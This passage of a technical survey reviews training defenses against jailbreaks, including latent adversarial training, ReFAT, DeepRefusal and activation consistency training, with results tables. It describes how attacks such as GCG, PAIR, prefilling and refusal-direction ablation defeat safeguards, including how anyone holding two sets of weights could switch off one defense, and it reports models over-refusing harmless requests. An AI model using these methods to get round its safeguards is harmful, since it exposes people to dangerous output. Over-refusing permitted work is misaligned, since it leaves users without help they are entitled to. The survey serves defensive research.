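$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \le \epsilon} \; -\log \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

The attack uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves δ a small distance in the direction that lowers this loss. If δ becomes longer than ε, the method scales it back to length ε. For example, if ε is 6 and a step produces δ = (6, 8), which has length 10, the method multiplies δ by 0.6 to get (3.6, 4.8). Without this limit, the attack could overwrite the prompt's activations entirely, leaving the model no information with which to recognize a harmful request.

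The attack perturbs the residual stream at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit on the size of the perturbation at each layer. Sheshadri and colleagues found that four evenly spaced layers usually worked better than one. The attack changes activations only at the prompt's tokens, because the attack and the defense train on different answers and a perturbation of the answer's tokens would not carry over from one to the other.

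Second, the developer holds the perturbation fixed and updates the model's weights to lower the opposite loss:

$$L_{\text{defense}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, \delta) - \log\big(1 - \pi_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x, \delta)\big)$$

These are R2D2's two losses with the perturbation in place of the suffix. Training on them alone could produce a model that refuses everything, so the researchers added a loss on harmless conversations, without any perturbation. For Llama-2, this was the ordinary fine-tuning loss. For Llama-3, it was the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the original model and those of the model in training, which penalizes any change in the model's predictions on harmless text. The KL loss generally preserved ability better, and it doesn't require the sample conversations to be as good as what the model would write itself.

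The paper selected ε by trial and error. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) re-implemented the method as a baseline, with a limit of 6.0, 16 gradient steps for each attack, and 500 training steps. It perturbed the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24.

### Results against jailbreaks

The table gives Sheshadri and colleagues' results for Llama-3-8B, averaged over three training runs. The middle column shows refusal training with the same toward and away losses but no perturbations. The last column adds perturbations of both the embeddings and the hidden layers. All figures are percentages except those for MT-Bench, which run from 0 to 1.

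| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG success | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| Prefilling success | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| PAIR success | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
| AutoPrompt success | 15.1 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Many-shot with GCG, success | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| MT-Bench, one turn | 0.839 | 0.836 | 0.829 |
| Compliance with harmless requests | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

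In 2024 this was a strong result for a model that kept nearly all of its measured ability. But refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG and prefilling. The perturbations made the clearest difference against PAIR, whose success rate rose with refusal training alone and fell only when the perturbations were added. PAIR uses another language model to reword requests, a kind of attack that R2D2 had handled poorly.

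The Llama-3 results don't separate the effects of hidden-layer and embedding perturbations. On Llama-2, embedding perturbations had already reduced GCG's success rate from 16.8% to 1.9%, so hidden-layer perturbations could reduce it little further. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for hidden-layer perturbations, because it tests both CAT and LAT on Llama-3-8B. PAIR succeeded 25% of the time on the original model, 26% after CAT and 2% after LAT.

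The attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. Sheshadri and colleagues used StrongREJECT's automatic judge and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes it reported were false positives. For GCG on the original Llama-3-8B, HarmBench's classifier gave a success rate of 59.6%, compared with 19.7% from StrongREJECT, though the ranking of the methods stayed similar. The researchers also found through manual testing that the trained model would explain how to make a weapon if the question looked like homework about the weapon's history. None of the six automatic attacks was designed to target LAT.

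LAT also required much less compute than R2D2. The combined training with LAT needed 9 times as many passes through the model as refusal training, while R2D2 needed 6,558 times as many. This comparison comes from Llama-2, since the researchers did not train a Llama-3 model with R2D2. The gap was much smaller in GPU hours. R2D2 used about 36 times as many as LAT.

Sheshadri and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B with an untargeted version of LAT, in which the inner attack only made the refusal less likely. This version damaged general ability less than targeted LAT did. It was about as robust or slightly less robust against most attacks, but much less robust against GCG and prefilling, which both rely on an answer that opens by complying. This is probably because the inner attack can prevent a refusal by making the model produce nonsense, and learning to recover from nonsense doesn't prepare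 the model well to stop an answer that has begun to comply.

### Backdoors and unlearning

The same paper used targeted LAT to remove backdoors and dangerous knowledge. It took five models with known backdoors and trained them with DPO, without using the triggers. A reward model then scored how safe their answers were when the trigger was present. For one model, the score rose from −12.9 to −8.7 with DPO alone and to 2.7 with DPO and LAT. LAT also produced large improvements on the other four. In the unlearning experiments, Zephyr-7B initially answered 62.5% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology correctly. Training it to do badly on related documents lowered this to 37.4%, and adding LAT lowered it to 26.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. LAT suppressed the knowledge more thoroughly than the other methods but did not erase it. Training on just two examples, up to 20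 times, recovered an average of 59.9% of the lost performance for the methods with LAT, compared with 74.7% for those without it.

### Lost ability and over-refusal

MMLU and one-turn conversation turned out to be weak tests of how much LAT harms a model's capabilities. Le and colleagues measured the same MMLU score for the Llama-3 LAT model as Sheshadri and colleagues did, 61.3%, but found that its score on the GSM8K math problems had fallen from 75.4% to 45.8%. Unlike MMLU, where each answer is a single letter, GSM8K requires several steps of reasoning, any of which can go wrong.

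The two groups' results differ more for Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues found that their LAT model complied with 96.2% of harmless requests and that its MT-Bench score fell only from 0.633 to 0.586. Le and colleagues found that a Llama-2 LAT model answered just 13% of harmless requests, compared with 78% for the original, and scored 0.189 on MT-Bench. They used two turns of conversation instead of one, but this can't explain the gap in MT-Bench scores, because their first-turn score was only 0.238. Differences in the system prompt or the trained model seem more likely causes. Sheshadri and colleagues had warned that LAT was hard to configure and that its results depended on the choice of data, layers and perturbation size, so a developer who follows the published method could still get a model that refuses most harmless requests.

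Models trained with LAT wrongly refuse harmless requests most often when the requests sound dangerous. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, trained three models with targeted LAT and tested them on OR-Bench, a collection of such requests. Llama-3-8B refused 38.4% of them after LAT, up from 10.0%. On a harder subset of OR-Bench, Le and colleagues found that their LAT model refused 99.6%. The compliance test in the original paper also used harmless requests written in the style of harmful ones but showed almost no over-refusal, probably because those requests were easier to recognize as harmless.

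### The refusal direction after training

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) tests whether LAT spreads refusal over more directions in Llama-2-7B-Chat. This might be expected, since the model has to keep refusing while training perturbs its activations. The paper compares the original model with a version trained on embedding perturbations and another trained with untargeted LAT at layer 4.

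For each model, the researchers took 100 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt and computed the difference between the two prompts' activations at the last token in layer 14. They then applied singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for as much of these differences as possible, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for as much of the rest as possible, and so on.

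| Model | First component | Second component | Refusal after ablating its own direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4% | 4.8% | 20.4% |
| Embedding perturbations | 43.8% | 4.8% | 38.1% |
| Untargeted LAT | 54% | 20% | 16.9% |

After LAT, two components account for about 75% of the differences, compared with 54% in the original model. Most of the increase comes from the second component, so the differences became more concentrated in a plane rather than along a single line.

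The last column shows what share of 520 harmful requests each model still refused when the researchers ablated the difference-in-means direction computed from that model. The LAT model refused the smallest share, clearly less than the model trained on embedding perturbations, but its difference from the original model could be chance because their confidence intervals overlap. When the researchers instead used directions taken from the other models, the LAT model resisted somewhat better than those models did.

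A direction from another model may miss much of the LAT model's second component, which would explain why it works less well on that model. The LAT model's own direction was the most effective one on all three models, including the original. LAT may therefore have mainly provided a better estimate of a direction that the models share, rather than making the model much easier to break. An attacker who has the LAT model's direction can use it against the original model too, so the original model's 20.4% makes it look safer than it is.

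Abbas and colleagues studied one model and the untargeted form of LAT, so their results may not apply to the targeted form. Casper and colleagues did not design LAT to withstand attacks that change a model's activations. ReFAT, which removes the refusal direction during training, addresses those attacks more directly.

### Training against many perturbations at once

Targeted LAT always pushes the model toward a prepared harmful answer, and these answers are very similar. Real jailbreaks can make a model comply in many ways, such as by playing a character, writing code or switching languages. Chen and colleagues argue that a model trained against one kind of compliance may not resist the others.

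Their method uses no harmful answers. It learns a set of K vectors v_1 to v_K, each of length 1, and adds a multiple of one of them to every token's activation in an early layer. It then measures how far this moves the activations in a later layer, averaged over a batch of harmful prompts, and calls the average shift c_k. The inner step chooses the vectors to maximize

$$\lVert C \rVert_* \quad \text{where} \quad C = [c_1, \dots, c_K]$$

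This quantity, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It is large when the shifts are long and different from one another. It is about 4.2 for two identical shifts, (3, 0) and (3, 0), and 6 for two perpendicular ones, (3, 0) and (0, 3). An average shift can be long only if the vector moves different prompts in roughly the same way. The objective has no term for harm, but pushing hard against the model's usual response to harmful prompts turns out to produce compliance. After the inner step, different vectors led to role-play, code, other languages or direct answers.

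The outer step trains the model to refuse harmful prompts under all of these perturbations, and to answer harmless prompts as the original model would. The table compares the method with targeted LAT. The attack columns show average StrongREJECT scores from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. TAP rewrites requests with another language model, as PAIR does, and CodeChameleon disguises them as coding tasks.

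| Model | Training | GCG | TAP | CodeChameleon | Refusals on OR-Bench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 49.9 | 34.3 | 23.3 | 5.6 |
| | Targeted LAT | 6.9 | 17.7 | 19.9 | 21.5 |
| | Target-free | 1.3 | 11.6 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 29.8 | 21.2 | 22.3 | 10.0 |
| | Targeted LAT | 4.5 | 7.8 | 19.2 | 38.4 |
| | Target-free | 2.2 | 6.3 | 8.3 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.3 | 65.5 | 25.9 | 1.2 |
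| | Targeted LAT | 9.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 4.7 |
| | Target-free | 3.2 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 4.2 |

The results for CodeChameleon support the argument best. Targeted LAT hardly changed the attack's scores on any of the models, while the new method cut them by more than half. The new method's advantage in over-refusal is harder to interpret because Chen and colleagues included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts in their training data. This would explain part of the advantage if the competing methods did not train on those prompts.

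Chen and colleagues attribute the extra robustness to the variety of the perturbations. On Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar vectors protected the model as well as all 512 did, and both sets worked better than a single targeted perturbation. This shows that 64 vectors are enough, but without a comparison to 64 similar vectors, it doesn't show that they have to be dissimilar.

### Training on personality traits

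Le and colleagues replaced the harmful requests in the training data with 66 statements about personality, such as "I choose words with care". They trained the model to agree with the 45 statements that describe desirable traits and disagree with the 21 that describe undesirable ones, while perturbing its activations to push it toward the opposite answer. Training took 5 to 10 minutes, compared with 45 to 90 minutes for LAT.

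On Llama-3-8B, this reduced GCG's success rate from 27% to 0% and PAIR's from 25% to 3%, about as low as with LAT. GSM8K accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 73.7%. When the researchers reversed the answers so that the model agreed with the undesirable traits, TAP's success rate rose from 26% to 38%. The gain therefore depends on the content of the statements and is not just a general effect of training with perturbations.

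The method reduced GCG's success rate on Llama-2 only from 40% to 34%. The Llama-3 model also refused 97.3% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench's hard subset. Le and colleagues count this as an improvement over LAT's 99.6%, but a model that refuses nearly everything that sounds dangerous has not learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The Llama-3 model may have become more cautious in general, which would also explain its resistance to attacks.

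### Low-rank LAT

He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, tried to make LAT cheaper still. They left the model's weights alone and trained only a small correction to its activations at one layer:

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh)$$

The matrix R defines a few directions. The correction replaces the activation's components along these directions with new values, Wh + b, and leaves everything else unchanged. It has the same form as directional ablation, except that both the directions and the new values are learned. The researchers also computed the perturbations on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed. Together these changes reduced the computation per training step by an average of 29.6%, and the number of trainable parameters was about 0.01% of the full model's.

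The experiments covered only classifiers for tasks such as judging film reviews, so the results don't show whether the method preserves refusal in a chat model. Against classifiers built on Llama-3.1-8B, GCG attacks succeeded 97% of the time with no defense, 2% with full LAT and 15% with the method that needs less compute.

The correction's effect depended heavily on which tokens and layers it was applied to. On a smaller model, GCG succeeded 61% of the time when only the last token was corrected and 26% when the last 20 were. He and colleagues prove that correcting the last token can't generally block an attack, because later layers still bring in information from earlier, uncorrected tokens. GCG suffixes use the same route through attention in chat models. Corrections in the last layers also worked poorly, probably because the attack had already spread through the model.

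## Training experiments that remove the refusal direction during training

Latent adversarial training searches for a new perturbation for every batch of harmful prompts. Yu and colleagues developed refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) to avoid this search. The attacks they had studied all reduced the component of the activations along the refusal direction, so removing that component might imitate the attacks. ReFAT removes it while the model learns to refuse, so the model has to find another basis for refusing.

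### The direction against 99 random perturbations

Skipping the search makes sense only if removing the direction does nearly as much damage as the perturbation a search would find. To check this, Yu and colleagues took HarmBench requests that a model refuses and scored how strongly it favors a refusal y_r over a compliant answer y_c:

$$z = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\log \pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}$$

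For each request, the activations were perturbed 100 times, using 99 random unit vectors and the refusal direction scaled to unit length, and the results were ranked by z. On Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, refusal directions computed in the last few layers ranked close to the worst of the 100.

This is weaker support than it sounds, because random vectors are easy to outperform. Nearly all of them are close to perpendicular to the refusal direction, and a gradient search might still find something much worse. The last layers are also the ones that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search.

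Another problem is that the printed formulas add the refusal direction instead of subtracting it, and z as written gets smaller when a refusal becomes more likely. For example, z is 0.1 when the log-probabilities are −10 for the refusal and −100 for compliance, and 10 when the two values are swapped. If the formulas are taken literally, the test would show that adding the direction strengthens refusal. These are probably notation errors, but the evidence for ReFAT has to come from how the trained models behave.

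### The training loss

ReFAT is ordinary fine-tuning with one change. Let D_r be a set of harmful requests with refusals as answers, D_u a set of harmless requests with helpful answers, H the activations of a request, and R the difference-in-means vectors, one for each layer. The loss is

$$L(\theta) = -p\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H - R)\big] - (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x, H)\big]$$

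The first term trains the model to refuse harmful requests when the direction is removed, the second to refuse them when it is intact, and the third to keep answering harmless requests. Yu and colleagues tried four values for the removal probability p and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between safety with and without an attack.

The removal is described as ablation, but the formula and pseudocode subtract the whole vector R, which has a slightly different effect. If harmful prompts average 7 along the direction and harmless ones average 1, then R has length 6. Subtracting it takes a typical harmful prompt from 7 to 1, whereas ablation would take it to 0. A harmful prompt that starts at 9 ends at 3 after subtraction, so it keeps some of its signal.

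The direction moves as the weights change, so the method recomputes it every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts drawn from the training data. It removes the direction only in the last three quarters of the layers. The training data consisted of 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 XSTest prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless. One pass worked best, and further passes raised attack success.

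The refusal direction is removed only during training. The trained model runs as an ordinary model with new weights and needs no extra computation, and a person who downloads it can't simply leave the defense out.

### Results on three models

Yu and colleagues attacked each trained model with 400 requests from HarmBench and AdvBench and averaged the verdicts of three automatic judges. Their ablation attack sets the component along the refusal direction to its average on harmless prompts. On Llama-3-8B, that average is far from zero, and setting the component to zero doesn't reliably stop the model from refusing. The table's attack columns give success rates in percent, and the last column gives the percentage of harmless XSTest prompts that the model answered.

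| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Ablation | MT-Bench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | 7.24 | 97.2 |
| | Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 6.85 | 96.4 |
| | CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 6.94 | 96.6 |
| | LAT | 9.06 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 6.54 | 98.0 |
| | ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 6.98 | 97.6 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 63.5 | 69.7 | 85.6 | 7.02 | 92.4 |
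| | Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 70.0 | 6.70 | 88.4 |
| | CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 67.2 | 6.85 | 83.6 |
| | ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 21.1 | 6.94 | 88.4 |
| Gemma-7B | None | 61.4 | 38.4 | 92.8 | 6.60 | 89.2 |
| | Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 44.2 | 6.46 | 88.4 |
| | CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 64.4 | 6.50 | 87.9 |
| | ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.75 | 18.8 | 6.53 | 88.7 |

Refusal training, which used the same data as ReFAT but did not remove the refusal direction, barely changed Llama-3-8B, so the removal accounts for ReFAT's improvement on that model. ReFAT did best against ablation, which is what it trains for. Its 10.4% under ablation on Llama-3-8B is not far above the same model's 7.6% with no attack. Its lead over the other methods against PAIR is more impressive, because PAIR only rewrites prompts and does not ablate the direction. LAT and CAT both did better than ReFAT against GCG on Llama-3-8B. The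 comparison with LAT is loose, because Yu and colleagues used a model that Sheshadri and colleagues had already trained on other data.

With the refusal direction ablated, the original Llama-3-8B tends to open in a friendly tone and then comply. The ReFAT model also opens oddly, with lines such as "The old 'don't do this' alert!", but then refuses. It seems to have learned during training to refuse even after a bad start.

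### Costs in ability, over-refusal and compute

ReFAT lowered MT-Bench scores by at most 0.26 points and MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points. After ReFAT training, Llama-3-8B refused none of 5,700 MMLU questions, Mistral refused two and Gemma refused six. The XSTest scores look just as good, but the training data included other prompts from XSTest.

ReFAT did much worse on a different test of over-refusal. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) trained their own ReFAT models and tested them on 130 harmless prompts from OR-Bench that sound alarming. Refusals rose from 10.0% to 29.2% on Llama-3-8B, from 22.5% to 45.7% on Mistral-7B and from 13.1% to 23.8% on Gemma-7B.

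ReFAT takes less compute than R2D2, CAT and LAT, but the reduction is smaller than Yu and colleagues state. Per training step, they count 1.5 forward passes and one backward pass for ReFAT, and 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes for R2D2. ReFAT's extra half pass matches the compute needed to recompute the direction, since 64 prompts every four steps is 16 per step, or half a batch of 32. They report that ReFAT uses 1,700 times fewer total passes than R2D2, but that ratio counts only forward passes (2,566 / 1.5 ≈ 1,711). With backward passes included, it is 2,572 / 2.5, or about 1,030. The reported factor of 10 over CAT and LAT likewise falls to 8.8.

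### Failures and attempts to reproduce the results

Some GCG suffixes still jailbroke the ReFAT version of Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues noticed that these often pushed the model into another language or register. One harmful answer was in Italian, another in slangy English. They show only a few such cases and don't report how common they are. The harmless prompts used to compute the direction were ordinary English instructions, so the training may have removed a signal specific to that kind of text and taught the model little about other kinds. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied prompts.

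Other researchers have struggled to match ReFAT's original results. Coalson and Hong (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because it has no official code and they couldn't reliably reproduce its results. Yi and colleagues' version worked well on Llama-3-8B, where it cut GCG's success rate from 20.8% to zero and PAIR's from 62.4% to 23.9%. On Mistral-7B, it cut PAIR's success rate only from 85.5% to 72.3%, whereas Yu and colleagues had reported a fall from 69.7% to 21.8%. On Qwen2-7B, it made almost no difference to either attack.

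An attack that combines a fixed template with a random search for suffix tokens still succeeded 88.1% of the time on Llama-3-8B trained with ReFAT, compared with 91.8% on the original model. Yi and colleagues used ReFAT as a baseline for their own method and may not have tuned it as carefully as its inventors did. Still, a developer who follows the published description of ReFAT can't count on getting the published results.

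### DeepRefusal

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, changed three things. Their method, DeepRefusal, computes a single direction before training, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure, and never updates it. It removes that direction at random places:

$$h'_{l,t} = h_{l,t} - Q_l\, M_{l,t}\; \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} h_{l,t})$$

Q_l is drawn at random for each layer and M_{l,t} for each token in that layer, and each equals 1 with probability p. The method removes the direction where both equal 1, which at p = 0.5 is about a quarter of all layer and token positions, in both the prompt and the response. The model therefore has to learn to refuse under many different patterns of removal. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal, which prepares the model for prefilling. Training took about 45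 minutes on one A100 GPU.

The table gives attack success in percent before and after training. CodeAttack disguises a request as a programming task.

| Model | Ablation | GCG | CodeAttack | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 92.5 → 0.2 | 24 → 2 | 87.1 → 0.2 | 86.8 → 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 90.4 → 36.9 | 34 → 6 | 49.0 → 0.0 | 30.1 → 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | not reported | 82 → 8 | 86.5 → 73.5 | 95.8 → 0.2 |
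| Gemma-7B | 78.9 → 0.0 | 46 → 0 | 89.6 → 0.0 | 17.5 → 0.0 |

These reductions are very large, except that ablation still worked on more than a third of requests to Llama-2-7B, and CodeAttack on nearly three quarters of requests to Mistral-7B. On Llama-3-8B, the defense also held against attacks using directions built in other ways, including the orthogonal and representationally independent directions of Wollschläger and colleagues. None of these attacks succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. Xie and colleagues report this test only for that model, where the defense was already strong.

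The experiments also tested harmful requests in French, Chinese, Tamil, Marathi and Malayalam. Their success rate on Llama-3-8B fell from 20–29% to under 1% in every language. This is encouraging given ReFAT's failures, but translated requests are an easier test than suffixes optimized to make the model switch from its usual language.

How often the training removes the direction matters a great deal. Xie and colleagues varied p on Llama-3-8B:

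| Removal probability p | Ablation success (%) | GCG success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7 | 50 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 79.7 | 34 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 73.5 | 22 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.0 | 2 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0 | 49.5 |

Protection against ablation arrives suddenly between 0.3 and 0.5, while protection against GCG builds up gradually. Beyond 0.5 the model gains almost nothing and refuses many more harmless requests. (The 3.3% at p = 0.5 doesn't match the 0.2% in the main results.)

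One of their comparisons conflicts with ReFAT. When they recomputed the direction during training, as Yu and colleagues do, ablation succeeded 75.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B instead of 0.2%. They say this happened because the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal. That is plausible, because Joad and colleagues found that two directions from different sets of 32 unsafe prompts could have very different effects. But prefilling also succeeded 76.2% of the time on this model, almost as often as on a version trained without the harmful openings. Something else may have gone wrong in that run, so it isn't good evidence against recomputing the direction.

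DeepRefusal kept MMLU scores nearly unchanged but lowered MT-Bench scores from 6.89 to 5.94 for Llama-3-8B and from 6.55 to 5.65 for Mistral-7B. Xie and colleagues say over-refusal did not rise significantly, but they give no figures for the undefended models, so readers can't check this. Coalson and Hong, who do give those figures, found that DeepRefusal cut the share of harmless XSTest prompts answered from 98% to 70% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 34% for Gemma-2-2B.

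Coalson and Hong also tested DeepRefusal against PAIR, which Xie and colleagues had not run. PAIR succeeded 26.0% of the time on Gemma-2-9B with DeepRefusal, down only slightly from 32.0%. Across five models and six prompt attacks, the average attack success rate was 3.3% with DeepRefusal and 2.1% with LAT. Against prompt attacks alone, removing the refusal direction during training has no obvious advantage over searching for perturbations, as LAT does.

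### Removing every direction found so far

A model trained with one refusal direction removed can still depend on another. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *INSEP* that ReFAT and DeepRefusal leave the activations for harmful and harmless prompts easy to separate, so someone with the weights can estimate a new direction and edit it out.

Coalson and Hong tried to prevent this by training in ten rounds. Each round uses gradient search to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, and then trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed together. If the columns of Q are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions found so far, the removal is

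$$h' = h - Q\,Q^{\top} h$$

On Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions from the finished model raised attack success only from 0% to 1%. In a control version where each training round removed only the newest direction, removing all ten afterwards raised success to 97%. Each round therefore has to remove the earlier directions along with the newest one, because otherwise the model can go back to them. The test covers only the ten directions that training had already removed, and a new search might find others. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suspect that by then the model was refusing through some nonlinear mechanism that a search for directions can't detect.

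The six prompt attacks succeeded an average of 1.6% of the time against the method, and the difference from LAT could be due to chance. The method caused less over-refusal, with the trained models answering an average of 79.6% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 61.2% after LAT, 59.6% after DeepRefusal and 92.4% with no defense. Its training data included 200 other XSTest prompts, which probably improved this result. An attack that scrambles word order still succeeded 21.5% of the time on Gemma-2-9B.

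### Correcting over-refusal while the model runs

Yi and colleagues accept some over-refusal during training and correct for it later. Their method, LATPC, begins much like ReFAT but removes only part of the difference between harmful and harmless prompts. It selects the 30% of activation entries that vary least from one pair of prompts to the next and subtracts 0.6 times the average difference in those entries. The rationale is that stable entries carry the refusal signal. But an entry that is always the same for both kinds of prompt is also stable, so this rule can select entries unrelated to refusal.

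The correction happens when someone uses the model. At each layer, a linear classifier with weights w and offset b estimates the probability that a prompt is harmless but sounds harmful. If the estimate exceeds a low threshold P₀, the method moves the activation along w by just enough to bring it down to P₀:

$$h' = h + \delta\,\frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}, \qquad \delta = \frac{\sigma^{-1}(P_0) - w \cdot h - b}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

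The function σ⁻¹ converts a probability to log-odds. For example, with w = (0.6, 0.8), b = 0 and h = (5, 5), the log-odds are 7, which corresponds to a probability of 99.9%. A threshold of 1% corresponds to log-odds of −4.6, so the activation moves back by 11.6.

The table gives the percentage of alarming but harmless OR-Bench prompts that each model refused.

| Model | No defense | LATPC training only | With correction | ReFAT |
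|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 | 29.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| Gemma-7B | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 | 23.8 |

The correction helps a lot, but it mostly repairs damage that the method's own training caused. Even with it, the models refuse at least twice as many of these prompts as the original models do. Yi and colleagues' main results list 26.2% for Llama-3-8B instead of 36.2%, which would put LATPC slightly ahead of ReFAT on that model.

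The correction could also weaken the defense, since the classifier never trains on harmful prompts and might mistake them for harmless ones. This seems to have happened on Mistral-7B, where the success rate of the random-search attack rose from 10.7% to 26.4%. On Llama-3-8B it fell from 67.9% to 13.8%, which is hard to explain, and another table in the paper gives 30.8% for what appears to be the same test. PAIR succeeded 17.0% of the time against LATPC on Llama-3-8B, compared with 23.9% against ReFAT and 11.3% against targeted LAT. On Qwen2-7B, PAIR still succeeded against LATPC 73.6% of the time.

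### Activation consistency training for reasoning models

The methods so far take the refusal signal away and train the model to manage without it. Shah, Brinkmann and Angell (2026), in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training*, instead train the model to keep the signal when an attacker disguises the request. They pair a plain harmful request x with a jailbreak version x′ and compare activations at the tokens that end both prompts. These are usually about six template tokens, including the first ones of the model's reasoning. The loss is

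$$L(\theta) = \sum_{l}\sum_{t \in T} \big\lVert h_\theta^{(l,t)}(x') - h_0^{(l,t)}(x) \big\rVert^2$$

where T is the set of shared tokens, h_θ comes from the model in training and h_0 from the original. The disguised request should thus look to later layers just like the plain one, which the original model usually refuses. The same loss on harmless prompts keeps their activations where they were. About 100 pairs and 100 harmless prompts were enough for each model, and the training needs no example answers.

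Shah and colleagues tested the defended models with an adaptive attack. For each one, they used reinforcement learning to train a separate language model to write jailbreaks against it, then gave the attacker 40 tries per request. They compared activation consistency training with output consistency training, which teaches the model to answer the jailbreak with the reasoning and response it gave to the plain request. The success columns give the percentage of requests on which at least one try worked.

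| Model | No defense | Output consistency | Activation consistency | MMLU before → after activation training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 | 1 | 83.1 → 75.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 30 | 0 | 80.3 → 75.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 36 | 14 | 60.9 → 57.4 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 57 | 33 | 69.6 → 66.9 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 15 | 0 | 75.9 → 70.1 |

This is a harder test than most attacks on ReFAT or LATPC, though the attacker was a small model that practiced on only 15 requests and could not use gradients. The loss of ability is also larger. MMLU fell by 2.7 to 7.9 points, and on every model it fell more than with output consistency training.

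The defense seems to act before the reasoning starts. Shah and colleagues replaced each defended model's chain of thought with one in which the original model had decided to comply. All five defended models still refused at least 98% of the time, while most models with output consistency training followed the planted reasoning. The defense overrode this reasoning even though Yang and colleagues had found that a chain of thought can preserve a decision against later steering.

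The training may still leave the model with its original weakness. Shah and colleagues subtracted the original model's activations from the defended model's at the shared tokens and averaged the differences to get one direction per layer. On Qwen3-8B, adding ten times this direction to the original model made it refuse every jailbreak. Subtracting the same amount from the defended model cut its refusals from about 95% to 1.2%, and they read samples to confirm that the answers were harmful. Adding the direction also made the original model refuse 20.7% of harmless prompts. Adding half as much caused no refusals of harmless prompts, but the model then refused only 61.2% of jailbreaks.

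The smaller Qwen3-1.7B showed the same reversal, refusing 56.1% of harmless prompts when Shah and colleagues added the direction. The other three models gave only partial results. Phi-4-reasoning often produced empty answers under the intervention, Gemma-4-E4B kept refusing with the direction subtracted, and GPT-OSS-20B broke down. The researchers suspect they had not found the right layers or strengths for these models. On the two Qwen models at least, anyone with both the original and the defended weights could compute the direction and switch off the defense.

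## Training experiments with circuit breakers

Latent adversarial training and ReFAT make a model's refusal harder to break, while circuit breakers act when refusal fails, without changing the refusal decision itself. Zou and colleagues trained models so that the activations that would normally lead to harmful text can no longer produce it, whatever the prompt. Long answers help the defender because an attacker has to keep the model producing harmful text through every token, while the defense has to interrupt it only once.

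### Representation engineering and RMU

The method grew out of *Representation Engineering*, which focused on activations rather than individual neurons and their connections. Besides reading concepts from activations and adding vectors to them, the paper fine-tuned models with a loss computed directly on the activations, which builds the change in activations into the weights.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, extended the idea to unlearning, the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model. Their method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the activations that hazardous text produces. If h_θ is an activation in the model being trained and h_0 the same activation in the original model, the loss has the form

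$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x)\rVert^2$$

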